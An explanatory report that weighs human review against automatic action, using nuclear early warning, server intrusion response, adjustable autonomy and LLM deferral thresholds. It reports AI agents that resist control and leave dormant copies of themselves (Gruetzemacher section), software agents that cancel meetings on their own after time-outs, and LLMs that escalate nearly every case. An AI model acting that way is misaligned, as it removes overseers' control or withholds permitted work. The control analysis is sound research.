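The table below applies these formulas to a 30-day crisis. It uses the average of 143 alarms a year from the NORAD figures and a resolution time of 3.5 minutes. The decision times are the most likely values for launch on warning in the *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett and colleagues' article. Each row assumes that every alarm is of the kind shown and that Russia has as many alarms as the United States.

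| Apparent attack | Decision time | Alarms unresolved at the deadline | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, against the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Land-based missiles, against Russia | 16 minutes | 1% | 11% |
| Submarine missiles, against the United States | 3 minutes | 40% | 99% |
| Submarine missiles, against Russia | Almost none | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |

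The alarm rate is the same in every row, so the differences come only from decision time. Resolution time matters just as much. If operators averaged six minutes instead of 3.5, the chance in the first row would rise from 3.5% to about 33%.

Barrett and colleagues model the steps from a false alarm to a launch as a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a failure to occur. In calm times, a launch happens only if there is a serious false alarm, it reaches the level of a Missile Attack Conference, and the leaders decide to launch. The model multiplies the rate of serious false alarms by the probabilities of the other two steps. During a crisis there is an additional route, because a single unresolved indication may be enough to bring in the leaders.

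They ran the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The average chance of inadvertent nuclear war was 2% per year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The average fell to 1% under the assumption that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times.

### Which inputs are data

| Input | Values in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms per year | 43 to 255 | US counts, 1977–83 |
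| Second-stage alarms per year | 0 or 2 | US counts, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis per year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three past crises, depending on what counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Share of alarms that suggest land-based missiles | Anything from 0 to 100% | Judgement |
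| Chance that leaders launch, calm times | One third on average | One past case |
| Chance that leaders launch, crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No past case |

Only the first two rows are direct counts, and they are more than 40 years old. NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues applied the US counts to Russia too. They acknowledged that they based the exponential distribution of resolution times on mathematical reasoning, not records.

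In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a 1985 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh objected that earlier work by Sennott and Crissey counted every first-stage conference as a false alarm, although NORAD also used these conferences to evaluate test launches. According to Marsh, the number of conferences could rise because sensors had become more sensitive, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, or the military had changed its criteria for holding a conference. If many of the 999 conferences were routine, the table above overstates the danger. Marsh still found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning than under launch under attack, which requires confirmation from a second type of sensor.

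The last two rows of the inputs table matter most to the case for human approval because they represent the chance that a person refuses to act on a false alarm. In January 1995, Russia's warning system mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible submarine missile, and the leaders decided not to launch. Barrett and colleagues counted only this case. With one refusal and no launches, their statistical method gives an average launch probability of one third. For crises, where they counted no cases, it gives one half. In the model, human judgement therefore prevents between half and two thirds of the wars that a fully automatic system would start at this point, but that benefit is almost entirely an assumption.

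We can't infer much more from the absence of a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above about 8%. Their comparisons between policies are therefore more useful than their absolute figures. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual probability would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. This distance would give people more time to recognise false alarms, though it would not reduce their number. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the median would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%.

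### What a second look is worth

Extra time is useful only if someone uses it to get new evidence. Suppose the engineer in the server example phones the maintenance team and asks whether anyone is running a job on the flagged account. If the answer points to an attack in 90% of real attacks and 9% of false alarms, getting that answer multiplies the odds of an attack by 10, which raises the probability from 8.3% to 47%. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to 90% if it also pointed to an attack.

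Of the monitor's 1,089 alarms in 100,000 events, the first check would point to an attack in 171, of which 81 would be real. For the order system, where a mistaken isolation costs $1 million, isolating the system at every alarm loses $99 million overall, while isolating it only when the check points to an attack gains about $720 million, before counting the harm from delay.

It is fairer to compare the phone call with the same monitor at a stricter threshold, which gains about $600 million without human review. The call gains $120 million more, or about $1.5 million for each attack the engineer stops. If the damage doubles every five minutes, as in the earlier example, it reaches $1.5 million after about 53 minutes. If the engineer takes longer than that to make the call, the stricter monitor does better.

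This benefit depends on the check being independent of the alarm. Suppose the engineer reads the monitor's summary instead of phoning anyone. If the monitor misclassified a clumsy maintenance script as an attack, the summary will describe it as one. She might then approve isolation for 95% of the real attacks and 80% of the false alarms. With these assumed figures, her review multiplies the odds of a real attack by only 1.2 and raises the posterior from 8.3% to 9.7%, yet it gives an intruder as much extra time as a proper check would. If she approves both kinds equally often, her review adds no evidence.

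In November 1979, NORAD's headquarters received a false warning when software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow transferred its output to the regular warning display, according to the National Security Archive. Ten officers looking at that display would all have seen the same attack, so their reports would not have been independent evidence. They would have needed information from another source, such as the sensors.

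NORAD's figures suggest how much an independent source can help distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. Only six of the 999 first-stage conferences led to a second-stage one. If a real attack would always have got that far, reaching the second stage multiplied the odds that an attack was real by about 170. The true factor is probably lower, because some of the 999 were easy to dismiss. Barrett and colleagues estimate that waiting for a second type of sensor takes about five minutes of decision time when the apparent attack comes from land-based missiles, which still leaves the United States about 15 minutes and Russia about 11. With submarine missiles there may be no time for a second sensor, so a person would have to decide on the same evidence as an automatic launch system.

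During a crisis, a false alarm is more likely to be believed. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems, as writing that NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radar, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. High tension could therefore count as confirmation of a warning from one faulty sensor. Tension makes an attack more likely, so it belongs in the base rate. But during a crisis it is present whether the alarm is false or real, so it can't help anyone tell which it is.

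### When most alarms are false but action is cheap

Supporters of automation reply that a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself make automatic action wrong. When a mistaken isolation costs $50,000, an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being real is far above the 0.5% threshold for isolating automatically.

At that cost, even the engineer's phone call does harm. Isolating the servers at every alarm gains about $850 million per 100,000 events. Isolating them only after a check that points to an attack gains about $806 million, even if the check takes no time, because the engineer dismisses nine real attacks. An alarm the engineer dismisses still has a 1% chance of being real, which is twice the threshold, so isolating the servers is the right decision whatever the maintenance team says, and there is no reason to wait for the answer. For the order system, the threshold is 9.1%, and the call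 is so valuable because the answer determines whether isolation is worthwhile.

The same reply applies to Axelsson's site, which has 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. Acting on every alarm is better than ignoring them all if an average intrusion costs more than 50 times as much as a mistaken isolation. If disconnecting one workstation wastes $100 of someone's work, an average intrusion only has to cost more than $5,000. However, users who lose their connection three times a day may find a way around the responder, which would raise the cost of each mistake above $100.

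A low base rate also weakens the case for some responses to a warning more than others. Marsh notes that US bombers depend on early warning to take off before missiles arrive. Sending them up can be reasonable at a probability of attack far too low to justify launching a missile, because bombers can turn back. Nautilus Institute (2026), in a report on US Strategic Command's warning instructions, describes a regional warning doctrine that accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert people. Such a doctrine makes sense as long as the people alerted wait for better evidence before doing anything irreversible.

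## The case for shifting authority as time passes

A warning doctrine that alerts people early but delays irreversible steps until the evidence improves uses automation and judgement at different times. The organisation in the server example could do the same. It could page the engineer, wait a set time, and have the monitor isolate the servers if she hasn't answered, rather than choosing between isolating them at every alarm and waiting however long she takes.

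The table compares three rules for an engineer who answers in 20 minutes on nine nights out of ten and sleeps through the page on the tenth. It covers 100,000 events, of which one in 1,000 is a real threat, and assumes each mistaken isolation costs $50,000. The losses shown are those beyond what would occur if the engineer answered every page instantly.

| Rule | Extra mistaken isolations | Harm from delay | Total |
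|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at every alarm | $45 million | None | $45 million |
| Wait for the engineer, however long | None | $91 million | $91 million |
| Wait 21 minutes, then isolate | $4.5 million | $1.4 million | $5.9 million |

The combined rule costs about an eighth as much as automatic isolation, because the engineer judges nine alarms in ten and the monitor limits the damage when she sleeps through an alarm.

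People who favour such rules treat the choice as a schedule of who decides when. In Inagaki's takeoff model, for example, the pilot decides early in the run and the computer decides at the end. Inagaki argues more generally that designers should settle "who does what and when" instead of only who does what. Airline pilots usually handle navigation themselves during takeoff, often hand it to the automation while cruising, and may take part of it back to land.

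### Transfer-of-control strategies

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) expressed the idea mathematically. Earlier systems mostly made one choice, such as handing a decision to a person whenever the machine was uncertain, and kept to it. Scerri and colleagues instead plan a sequence of handovers in advance, called a transfer-of-control strategy. H(5)A means the machine asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and decides for itself if no answer comes. A alone means it acts at once, and H alone means it waits indefinitely.

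The value of a strategy depends on four things:

- **Decision quality, Q.** This is the expected value of a decision, including the cost of possible mistakes. Q_H is the person's and Q_A the machine's.
- **The response-time distribution, P(t).** It gives the probability density of an answer at each moment t.
- **The wait cost, W(t).** This is the loss from having no decision by time t. It rises until a deadline, after which further waiting costs nothing more.
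- **Actions that buy time.** Each has a price, and in return it sets the wait-cost clock back.

In the server example, the wait cost of an alarm is the delay harm D(t) multiplied by the probability that the threat is real. The expected utility (EU) of asking the person and taking control back at time T is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)·[Q_A − W(T)]

The integral covers every moment before T at which the person might answer. Each answer is worth her decision quality minus the cost of waiting for it. S(T) is the probability that she has not answered by T. In that case the machine decides, and its decision is worth its own quality minus the cost of waiting until T.

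### When to take control back

Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating this equation gives the best time for the handover. Suppose the person answers at a constant rate λ, so that she takes 1/λ minutes on average. Then

dEU/dT = e^(−λT)·[λ(Q_H − Q_A) − W′(T)]

where W′ is the rate at which the wait cost is rising. Waiting longer pays as long as the bracket is positive. If the wait cost rises faster and faster, the machine should take control back when

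W′(T) = λ(Q_H − Q_A)

If the machine waits one more minute, the human reviewer will answer in that time with a probability of about λ, and the answer will improve the decision by Q_H − Q_A. The machine should stop waiting when the loss from another minute of delay exceeds the expected improvement, which is about λ(Q_H − Q_A).

For example, suppose the person takes ten minutes on average (λ = 0.1 per minute), her decisions are worth 100 points more than the machine's, and the wait cost after t minutes is W = 10 × (2^(t/5) − 1), which roughly doubles every five minutes. Waiting gains an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 points a minute. The wait cost rises by 1.39 × 2^(t/5) points a minute, a rate that reaches 10 after about 14 minutes.

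| Time allowed | Chance of an answer in time | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 32 points |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 46 points |
| 14 minutes | 76% | 50 points |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 45 points |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 17 points |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | −229 points |

Shifting authority a few minutes too early or too late does little harm. Shifting it far too late is much worse than shifting it far too early, because the rare request that goes unanswered is so harmful.

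Halving either λ or the quality gap in this example brings the take-back time forward by five minutes, the doubling time. A person who answers slowly should therefore get less time to answer. If the gap were below about 14 points, the machine should not ask at all.

In the server example, where the engineer takes ten minutes on average, the rule gives a wait of about 42 minutes. Her judgement saves about $41,000 per alarm by avoiding mistaken isolations, so it is worth waiting for her until the damage is growing quickly.

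A constant response rate is a strong assumption, because it means that an engineer who has been silent for 40 minutes is as likely to answer in the next minute as she was at the start. In practice, a long silence suggests that she is asleep. The same rule works if λ becomes the chance per minute of an answer given the silence so far. For the engineer who answers in 20 minutes or not at all, this chance drops to zero after 20 minutes, so the monitor should take over then.

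The wait cost must also accelerate for a take-back time to exist. If the cost rises at a steady rate and the person's response rate is constant, waiting is either always worth it or never worth it. Scerri and colleagues show that, in that case, a machine that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the person indefinitely.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues worked out the theory after simpler rules had failed in their own office. The Electric Elves were software agents at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each user had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its hardest task was predicting whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but Friday had to infer it from sensors such as a location tracker.

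In the first version, Friday learned from users' answers what to do and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and the other people sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted alone. In daily use, this version produced some dramatic failures:

- It cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
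- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- It delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered a researcher for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The time-out returned some decisions to Friday while it was still bad at making them. Scerri and colleagues calculated that H(5)A works well when the user and Friday decide about equally well, and very badly when the user is ten times better. The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a learned rule each time, but it did not plan ahead and choose one long delay, which would have annoyed people less.

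The team replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next situation, and the reward or penalty. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation, taking later consequences into account. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations. The penalty for delaying a meeting grew with repeated delays, and the designers effectively ruled out a fourth. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

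The table shows what Scerri and colleagues calculated for four situations, using their estimates of the inputs.

| Situation | Act at once | Wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, delay the meeting, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
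| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative values come from a wait cost that grows exponentially and shouldn't be read as real losses. Comparing the other columns is more useful. Users in the office answered in about five minutes, while those reached on a handheld device took about an hour. When the meeting was large and the user was away, asking first was worth no more than acting at once.

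Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Agents made roughly half or more of the delays on their own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier failures recurred, and that the remaining mistakes were mostly requests made a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers were among the users, they did not run the two versions side by side, and the result of a mistake was usually no worse than a wasted meeting.

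Some decisions did not need such a complex model. Friday also ran auctions to choose presenters, and the wait cost and pattern of bids hardly changed between auctions. Three lines of code for "ask, then act" closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full model. A security team whose nights are much alike could probably use one well-chosen time-out at night and a different one during the day.

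### Why the machine asks most when delay has a middling price

Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday should ask its user. As the penalty increased, the count rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, a mistake did little harm, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should not reschedule. Friday needed to ask most often in between, where the right choice was unclear.

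The engineer's phone call to the maintenance team follows the same pattern. After the call, the probability of an attack is either about 1% or about 47%. If a mistaken isolation costs less than about $100,000, the monitor should isolate the servers in both cases, and if it costs more than about $9 million, it should leave them running in both cases. The call can change the decision only if the cost falls between those two figures. An organisation can therefore concentrate human review on actions that would be moderately expensive if mistaken, and set a fixed rule for those that would be very cheap or very expensive.

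### Holding actions

An automated system can allow more time for human review by postponing a meeting in an office or slowing the damage in a security incident. A holding action is a reversible step that limits the harm while a person decides and causes little disruption itself, such as disconnecting one machine or restricting one account.

Suppose the monitor can restrict the flagged account at a cost of $2,000 per alarm, and that doing so slows the damage from doubling every five minutes to doubling every 20. The table shows the cost over 100,000 events, which include 90 detected attacks and 999 false alarms.

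| Engineer answers after | Without the restriction | With the restriction, including its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $0.3 million | $2.2 million |
| 30 minutes | $5.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 1 hour | $369 million | $2.8 million |
| 7 hours | $900 million | $902 million |

If she answers quickly, the restriction wastes money on false alarms. If she sleeps until morning, the intruder still does the full $10 million of damage in each attack, a few hours later. Scerri and colleagues also found in their model that buying time was worth most when the chance of a response was neither very high nor very low. An organisation that relies on a holding action therefore still needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds.

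Full isolation can also be a holding action if the engineer can undo it. Suppose the $50,000 is the cost of a five-hour outage. If she restores harmless servers after 30 minutes, the mistake costs $5,000. Isolating the servers first then costs about the same as leaving them running for those 30 minutes, roughly $5,000 per alarm. If she takes longer, isolating first is cheaper. Scerri and colleagues left reversible decisions to future work, but such decisions matter a great deal for security, where many actions are easy to undo.

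The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on combat aircraft also moves from a mild step to a strong one. It warns the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Waiting does almost no harm until the aircraft nears the last point at which it can still clear the ground, but waiting past that point causes a crash. When the harm from waiting rises this late and this sharply, the take-back rule puts the handover very late, so the system needs an accurate estimate of that point.

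Sometimes a machine can help without taking over. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, although its pilots had begun an avoidance manoeuvre as soon as the ground-proximity warning sounded. They had forgotten to retract the speed brakes they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together. The pilots would have kept control of the aircraft while the automation corrected one setting that worked against their manoeuvre.

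### Graded containment of AI systems

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that have begun to operate outside human control. It distinguishes between circuit-breakers and escalation. Circuit-breakers are automatic measures, set up in advance and easy to reset, that slow systems down or disconnect them from each other while people investigate. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall quickly. Escalation is a series of increasingly severe steps, each needing authorisation from a higher level and staying in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

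He groups the measures into three classes by severity:

| Class | What it affects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Isolating a system, automatic kill switches |
| 1 | Important infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres, dividing up networks |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Cutting off electric power |

Gruetzemacher would generally not use circuit-breakers for Class 2, because a false positive would be so damaging. A power shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Under the action threshold F/(F + B), weak evidence justifies automatically isolating one system because F is low, but F is so large for a power shutdown that it needs near certainty. He allows automatic shutdown at extreme trigger levels where an incident has already damaged people's ability to respond. He also suggests that Class 2 measures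 might have to go ahead by default if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. This take-back rule would cover the most destructive action on the list, and a communications failure during a false alarm could trigger it.

He recommends circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, and escalation for an AI that deliberately resists control. The distinction is hard to apply in the first minutes, when the monitor has detected unusual activity and nobody knows the cause. This matters less at Class 0, where isolating a system is reasonable in both cases, than it does when deciding when to reconnect. After an accidental loss of control, people can restart the systems in a diagnostic mode once they have removed the faulty coordination between them. An AI that resists control may have left dormant copies of itself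 elsewhere that could resume when the restrictions end.

The framework is a proposal and includes no tests or estimates of how often a circuit-breaker would trip by mistake. Its strongest practical point is probably that organisations can install the mildest measures now with little political opposition, because power grids and nuclear plants already have similar ones.

### Moving control back and forth when incidents cluster

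In all these examples, time is measured from a single alarm. An organisation that runs an AI agent for days also has to decide how closely to supervise it between alarms, and when to trust it again after a mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this as a continuing choice between two arrangements. In one, a person directs the work with help from the AI and chooses how much effort to put into checking it. In the other, the AI works alone with only a small automatic safeguard.

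They distinguish incidents in which the AI gets the state of the project wrong from incidents in which it takes or proposes an invalid action. The central assumption is that one incident makes others more likely for a while. An agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again. The rate of incidents of type i at time t is

rate_i(t) = μ_i + Σ φ_ij(t − s)

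The sum runs over all past incidents, where s is the time of the incident and j its type. The baseline μ_i is the rate without any recent incidents, and φ_ij is the amount a past incident adds to the rate, which shrinks with time. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process. Suppose an agent's baseline is 0.1 incidents per hour, and each incident adds 0.4 per hour, an effect that halves every hour. The rate is five times the baseline just after an incident and one and a half times the baseline three hours later.

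In the simulations, checking weakens the effect of past incidents and leaves the baseline unchanged. Project quality rises with productive work, fluctuates more when the incident rate is high, and drops with each error about the state of the project. The supervisor tries to maximise

expected value of progress and final quality − operating and checking costs − a penalty for instability − the costs of switching

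Control can pass from the agent to a person or back. The supervisor sets the average rate of switching, and chance determines when each switch happens. At a rate of one switch per ten minutes, the chance that a person has taken over within five minutes is only 39%. Yan and colleagues therefore say that their model does not cover emergency stops, so it is a poor guide to the two-in-the-morning alarm. It is better suited to deciding how much freedom the agent should have for the rest of the week.

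### Do incidents cluster in practice?

Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict later ones in two sets of records. One set, AgentLogs, contains the activity of coding agents on GitHub. The team fitted its model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. The model predicted the timing of those incidents better with incident history than without it, by 10 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3 to 18). That is about a 20% higher likelihood per incident, on average.

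The other dataset, ODCV-Bench, records agents working on tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. It has 270 failures among 9,017 decisions, and history again improved the predictions modestly. Neither result is strong evidence. Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory and the incident labels provisional, and they chose the larger test set for AgentLogs after trying other versions of the model.

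Better prediction also doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. A difficult task produces several mistakes close together even if none causes another. The comparison accounted for the code repository and the age of the session, but difficulty can vary even within one repository and at the same session age. If errors cause further errors, a person who catches one early prevents others. If the task is simply hard, the agent will have as much trouble with the next step after the correction. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which putting wrong steps into a model's context made its later steps less accurate. This supports a causal effect, but the effect did not appear in the tested models that reason at length before they answer.

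### What the simulated policies did

The delegation results come entirely from a simulation in which Yan and colleagues specified the effects of incidents and checking. They trained a policy by trial and error and gave it a fading memory of recent incidents. The scores below have no natural unit, and higher is better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with a person in control |
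|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Same policy without the memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

Switching with memory scored better than leaving either side in charge throughout. But when a person started in control, switching without memory scored worse than never switching. Of the eight learning methods Yan and colleagues tried, only the one in the first row beat permanent human control with that starting point. So a flexible schedule can do worse than a fixed one if its switching rule is poor.

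The best share of human control also depended heavily on the inputs. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time at the standard strength of clustering, 74% at 1.5 times that strength, and 1% at half of it. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the person's share from 76% to 14%. An organisation would need good estimates of both inputs before copying such a policy, and the agent logs don't show how much human checking reduces later incidents.

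When an AI agent's mistakes cluster, a recent mistake is a reason to supervise it more closely, but when attacks cluster, a confirmed attack is a reason to give the automated responder more freedom. In the server example, if a confirmed intrusion raised the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the next few hours, the break-even delay would fall from 45 minutes to about 28.

Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor learns of each incident as it happens. They acknowledge that late detection would let incidents build up before anyone took over, and could make continuous supervision more valuable. In the example where the added risk halves every hour, an engineer who hears of a mistake three hours late leaves the agent unsupervised while the risk is highest and takes over when most of the added risk has passed.

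## The case for sending only some cases to a person

The monitor in the server example raises 1,089 alarms in 100,000 events. Events that barely trip the alarm have a 0.7% chance of being attacks, while those with the highest scores are more likely than not to be attacks. A time-out limits how long the monitor waits for the engineer, but she still gets every alarm. Supporters of selective escalation would have the machine settle the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to the engineer.

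### Chow's reject rule and learning to defer

C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, published the basic rule in 1970. It lets a classifier reject a case instead of answering, at a price c, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The classifier should reject a case when its best answer is more likely than c to be wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which in the server example would be:

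- answer "attack" if the probability of an attack is above 1 − c
- answer "harmless" if it is below c
- reject the case if it is in between.

Let c be the cost of rejecting a case, meaning sending it to a person, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers when the probability of a "yes" is above 80% or below 20%, and rejects the cases in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision. If c is above 0.5, no case is worth rejecting, because the more likely of the two answers is wrong at most half the time.

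Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they usually aren't. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data.

The rule also doesn't account for how good the reviewer is. Later research on learning to defer does, and Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a classifier and a rejector together on an expert's decisions, so that the machine could learn to keep cases the expert tends to get wrong. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag found a training objective that gives the best division of cases between the machine and the expert, given enough data.

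### When a language-model agent should act

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. If the agent escalates, a person spends labour worth c_l. If it acts and is wrong, the mistake costs c_w. An agent with probability p of being right therefore expects to lose (1 − p)c_w by acting, and it should

act when p > 1 − c_l/c_w

The threshold is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a review, and 98% if it costs 50 times as much.

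DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, such as 91%. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. From each model's choices, they estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below, calculated by inverting their formula, shows how bad a mistake would have to be for that threshold to be right.

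| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

The prompts in this test did not mention costs. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would increase escalations as if mistakes had become five times as expensive. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. A threshold over 100% means the model would escalate most cases even if told its prediction was certain to be right. These figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to noisy data.

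An agent can also have the right threshold but misjudge its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if it overstates its chance of being right by some amount, its effective threshold is too low by the same amount, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. For example, if the correct threshold is 75% and the agent overstates its chance by ten points, it acts whenever its true chance of being right is at least 65%. At 65%, acting has an expected cost of 1.4 reviews, while asking costs one. A small bias does little harm because it affects only cases where the two options cost nearly the same. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, the added cost grows with the square of the bias, so a 40-point bias adds 16 times as much cost as a ten-point one.

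The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An organisation should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of action.

Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. When it could also reason at length, the share rose to 79%. Training it on worked examples of the calculation brought the share to nearly 100%, even on film preferences, which were not in the training data. Training taught the model to apply the rule, but it still needed a reliable accuracy figure, which the prompt supplied. Without that figure, the model made up an estimate, usually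 75% to 85%, and at the same cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

### Different costs for misses and false alarms

For the order system, where a mistaken isolation costs $1 million and a review costs $200, the formula would allow automatic isolation only above 99.98% confidence. Nearly every alarm would go to the engineer, partly because the formula leaves out several costs, starting with the difference in cost between a false alarm and a miss.

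Yu and colleagues include this difference in their model for a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In their illustrative scenario, a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs three, and a review costs one. If the reviewer is always right, the classifier should declare a day safe without review only when the probability that it is safe is at least 99%, but it can declare a day warm when that probability is at least 67%. For the order system, a miss costs $10 million, so the monitor should dismiss an event without review only if the probability of an attack is below 0.002%.

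A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a system dismisses alerts too easily. It used 73 attack cases from a two-day run. In one version, a person reviewed every alert. In another, a language model isolated the target when at least 80% confident of an attack, closed any alert it judged benign, and escalated the rest.

| | Person reviews every alert | Model escalates some alerts |
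|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The model took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless targets. Those two errors may be acceptable in exchange for speed, but containing 15 fewer attacks probably isn't. The study attributes part of that shortfall to the model closing alerts for real attacks. The model needed 80% confidence to isolate a target but had no confidence requirement for closing an alert. If a miss does more harm than a false alarm, closing an alert should require more confidence than isolating a target.

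### An imperfect reviewer

Yu and colleagues also allow for a reviewer who is right with probability a. In their rule,

cost of escalating = review cost + (1 − a)[q × cost of a miss + (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm]

where q is the probability of a real threat. The machine should escalate if this is less than the expected cost of its own mistakes.

They also show that review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on the escalated cases. That can be hard to achieve. Their scenario penalizes misses so heavily that the rule escalates even cases with a small risk of error, and the machine is right on 93% of the cases it escalates. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

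A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still lower costs, because misses and false alarms cost different amounts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who are 90% accurate. Raising the share of alerts they can review from 12% to 100% cuts the final false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cuts detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. At one threat per 1,000 events and $10 million per miss, the lost detections cost $86 million per 100,000 events. The extra review prevents about 11,900 wrongful actions, so it saves money only if each would have cost more than about $7,200, before counting labour and delay.

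### Delay harm

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for rejection can vary from case to case. That penalty can include the harm caused by delay. The extension below uses the server example's invented figures and is not from a published study.

cost of escalating = c + q[(1 − m_H)D(t) + m_H·L] + (1 − q)·f_H·F

Here m_H and f_H are the engineer's error rates on the cases she receives. Isolating at once costs (1 − q)F, so it is cheaper than asking her when

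q > [(1 − f_H)F − c] / [(1 − f_H)F + (1 − m_H)D(t) + m_H·L]

D(t) appears only in the denominator, so a longer delay lowers the confidence needed to act. The table applies this to the order system. From the second row on, the engineer wrongly dismisses 1% of real attacks and wrongly approves isolation for 10% of false alarms. Damage again doubles about every five minutes.

| Engineer | Dismiss below | Isolate at once above |
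|---|---|---|
| Perfect, answers instantly | 0.002% | 99.98% |
| Imperfect, answers instantly | 1.0% | 90% |
| Imperfect, takes 20 minutes | 1.0% | 89% |
| Imperfect, takes 45 minutes | 1.1% | 60% |
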